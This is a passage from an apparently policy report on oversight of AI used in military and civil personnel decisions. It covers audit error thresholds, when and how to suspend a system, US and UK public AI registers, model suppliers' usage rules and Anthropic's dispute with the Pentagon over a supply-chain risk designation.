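| Auditors find eight or more errors in a sample of 300 | Staff find what the errors have in common and reread every file that shares it |
| Infantry rates for the two groups differ by more than 5 points in one intake | Staff repeat the outcome and paired tests and remove the cause, or show that the post requires it |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 80 of 100 planted errors | Officers change how they review, then pass a new test |
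| The supplier changes the model without notice | The new version passes the tests on the 1,000 old files and the full tests |

The threshold of eight errors keeps false alarms rare but can miss error rates moderately above the accepted level. If the true error rate is the 1 percent that the agency accepts, a sample of 300 will contain three errors on average and eight or more in only about one audit in 85. If the true rate is 4 percent, the sample will contain at least eight errors about nine times in ten. At 2 percent, it will do so only about one time in four, so an agency that finds 2 percent intolerable needs larger samples.

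Some errors are too serious for the agency to wait for an error count before acting. If an officer signs an infantry assignment for a conscript whose medical record rules it out, the agency should check the other files for the same error within days and suspend the system if it finds a second case.

Suspending a system can also raise the question of what to do about its past decisions. In Australia, a review on the merits replaces one promotion with another, as in the 11 Services Australia cases. But the Merit Protection Commissioner's *'Serious defects' in recruitment* explains that some procedural failures are so fundamental that none of the promotions could stand and the agency would have to run the whole selection again. The invented agency needs a similar distinction. If one conscript's march time is wrong, it reassigns him. If the model has ignored the second half of every interview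 for the whole intake, officers can't fix the assignments case by case, because infantry places are limited and each correction moves someone else.

Suspension should be automatic once a named official outside the assignment office, or the outside auditor, confirms that a threshold has been crossed. Restarting the system would require a signed and published reason. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, but it lets each agency decide what counts as bad performance and whether to discontinue the system.

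A plan to suspend the model is useless if the agency can't work without it. If the invented agency has kept ten reviewers who read every file, it loses little by switching the recommendations off. If it has cut them to two, they can decide only 20 of the 100 files that arrive each day, at 45 minutes a file, and 1,600 conscripts would be waiting after 20 working days. An agency with so few reviewers should at least have prepared and rehearsed a simpler rule, such as a lottery among conscripts who meet the fitness standard.

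### Public registers

A public register lets outsiders learn that a system exists, which nobody who answered the 2025 email could do. The US inventory of federal AI uses is the largest such register. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies for each system's purpose, outputs and supplier, and any demographic variables it uses. For deployed high-impact systems, agencies must also state whether they have done the testing, impact assessment and independent review, and whether people can appeal. Agencies may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment.

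Civilian personnel systems do appear in it. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed an ICE tool that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to score job applicants' résumés. The department classed the tool as high-impact. ICE had begun using it that month, although its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review were all unfinished. FedScoop could not establish whether this was the tool that had misplaced recruits. The dates suggest it was not, since the faulty tool was already in use the previous autumn.

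By July the department had marked the résumé tool as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). OMB's rules require a retired system to appear in only one more inventory, so an applicant who suspects in 2028 that software rejected her may find no trace of it in that year's inventory. The department had also reclassified an identity-checking tool as not high-impact and removed the details of its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the agency had done the work and "then deleted the evidence of it." A register should keep every earlier version of an entry.

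The inventory has larger gaps. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information on risk. The inventory also leaves out whatever AI DOGE used. Agencies may report common office uses collectively, and OMB's list of such uses includes summarising a virtual meeting or interview, or a long report. An agency that decided its summaries of job interviews were not high-impact could therefore report them together with the minutes of staff meetings.

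Military personnel systems are missing from the inventory because the Defense Department is exempt from it. But OMB still requires the department to publish a summary of each waiver it grants from the minimum practices. If the Army waived a safeguard for a promotion tool, the summary might be the only public notice of the tool, and the department could publish just a number if the details were secret.

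Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers defence in principle, as the UK government lists the Ministry of Defence among the departments that must publish records. Officials had published 125 records across government by the time the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* was written. Some concern personnel. In December 2024, the digital team that supports the careers of senior civil servants published a record of a tool it had built with a language model, as it describes in Data in Government's *Is it possible to build responsible AI tools in Human Resources* (2025). Computer Weekly mentions a human resources tool at the science department and a writing assistant at the Ministry of Defence. The entry on the writing assistant would not tell a soldier whether software ranks her for promotion.

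Departments can also leave information out of a British transparency record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows this where publication would harm commercial interests or help people game the process, and the government planned from the start to add an exemption for national security. A conscription agency could invoke all three. Its record should at least give the system's name and purpose, the kinds of document it reads, the model version and the latest audit results, none of which would help a conscript avoid a particular posting.

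### Suppliers' rules and the Pentagon dispute

Companies that sell language models set conditions on their use. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and national security, without human review. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review output used in employment decisions such as résumé screening. The company clarified in September 2025 that this requirement applies where the output goes to consumers, so it may not cover an officer who uses the model inside an agency.

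Such rules give a cautious official an argument to use on an impatient superior, and a supplier that learns of a serious breach can cut the customer off. But neither company can see whether an officer spent 45 minutes on a file or 20 seconds. Conscripts are not parties to the contract and can't enforce it. An agency that downloads an open model may have no supplier monitoring its use. The rules also need staff to carry them out. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that a technology official at the US Agriculture Department had called human oversight of AI unworkable after the department's staff cuts.

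A government can also refuse a supplier's conditions. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon would accept no restrictions. After this dispute the administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Claude had appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, mostly at the State Department and the health department.

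On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

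The dispute was not about personnel decisions, and the Pentagon has not objected in this case to human review of promotions or postings. But the next supplier that wants to insist on such a review now knows how the government may respond to a disagreement. The government's argument also has some force for a conscription agency, because an unelected company that can alter or withdraw a model in the middle of a mobilisation has power over who goes to war. Both points favour putting the requirement for human review in a statute, so that it binds the agency whichever model it uses. They also favour keeping a copy of the model or a tested replacement, because a political dispute can take a system out of service as quickly as a failed audit.
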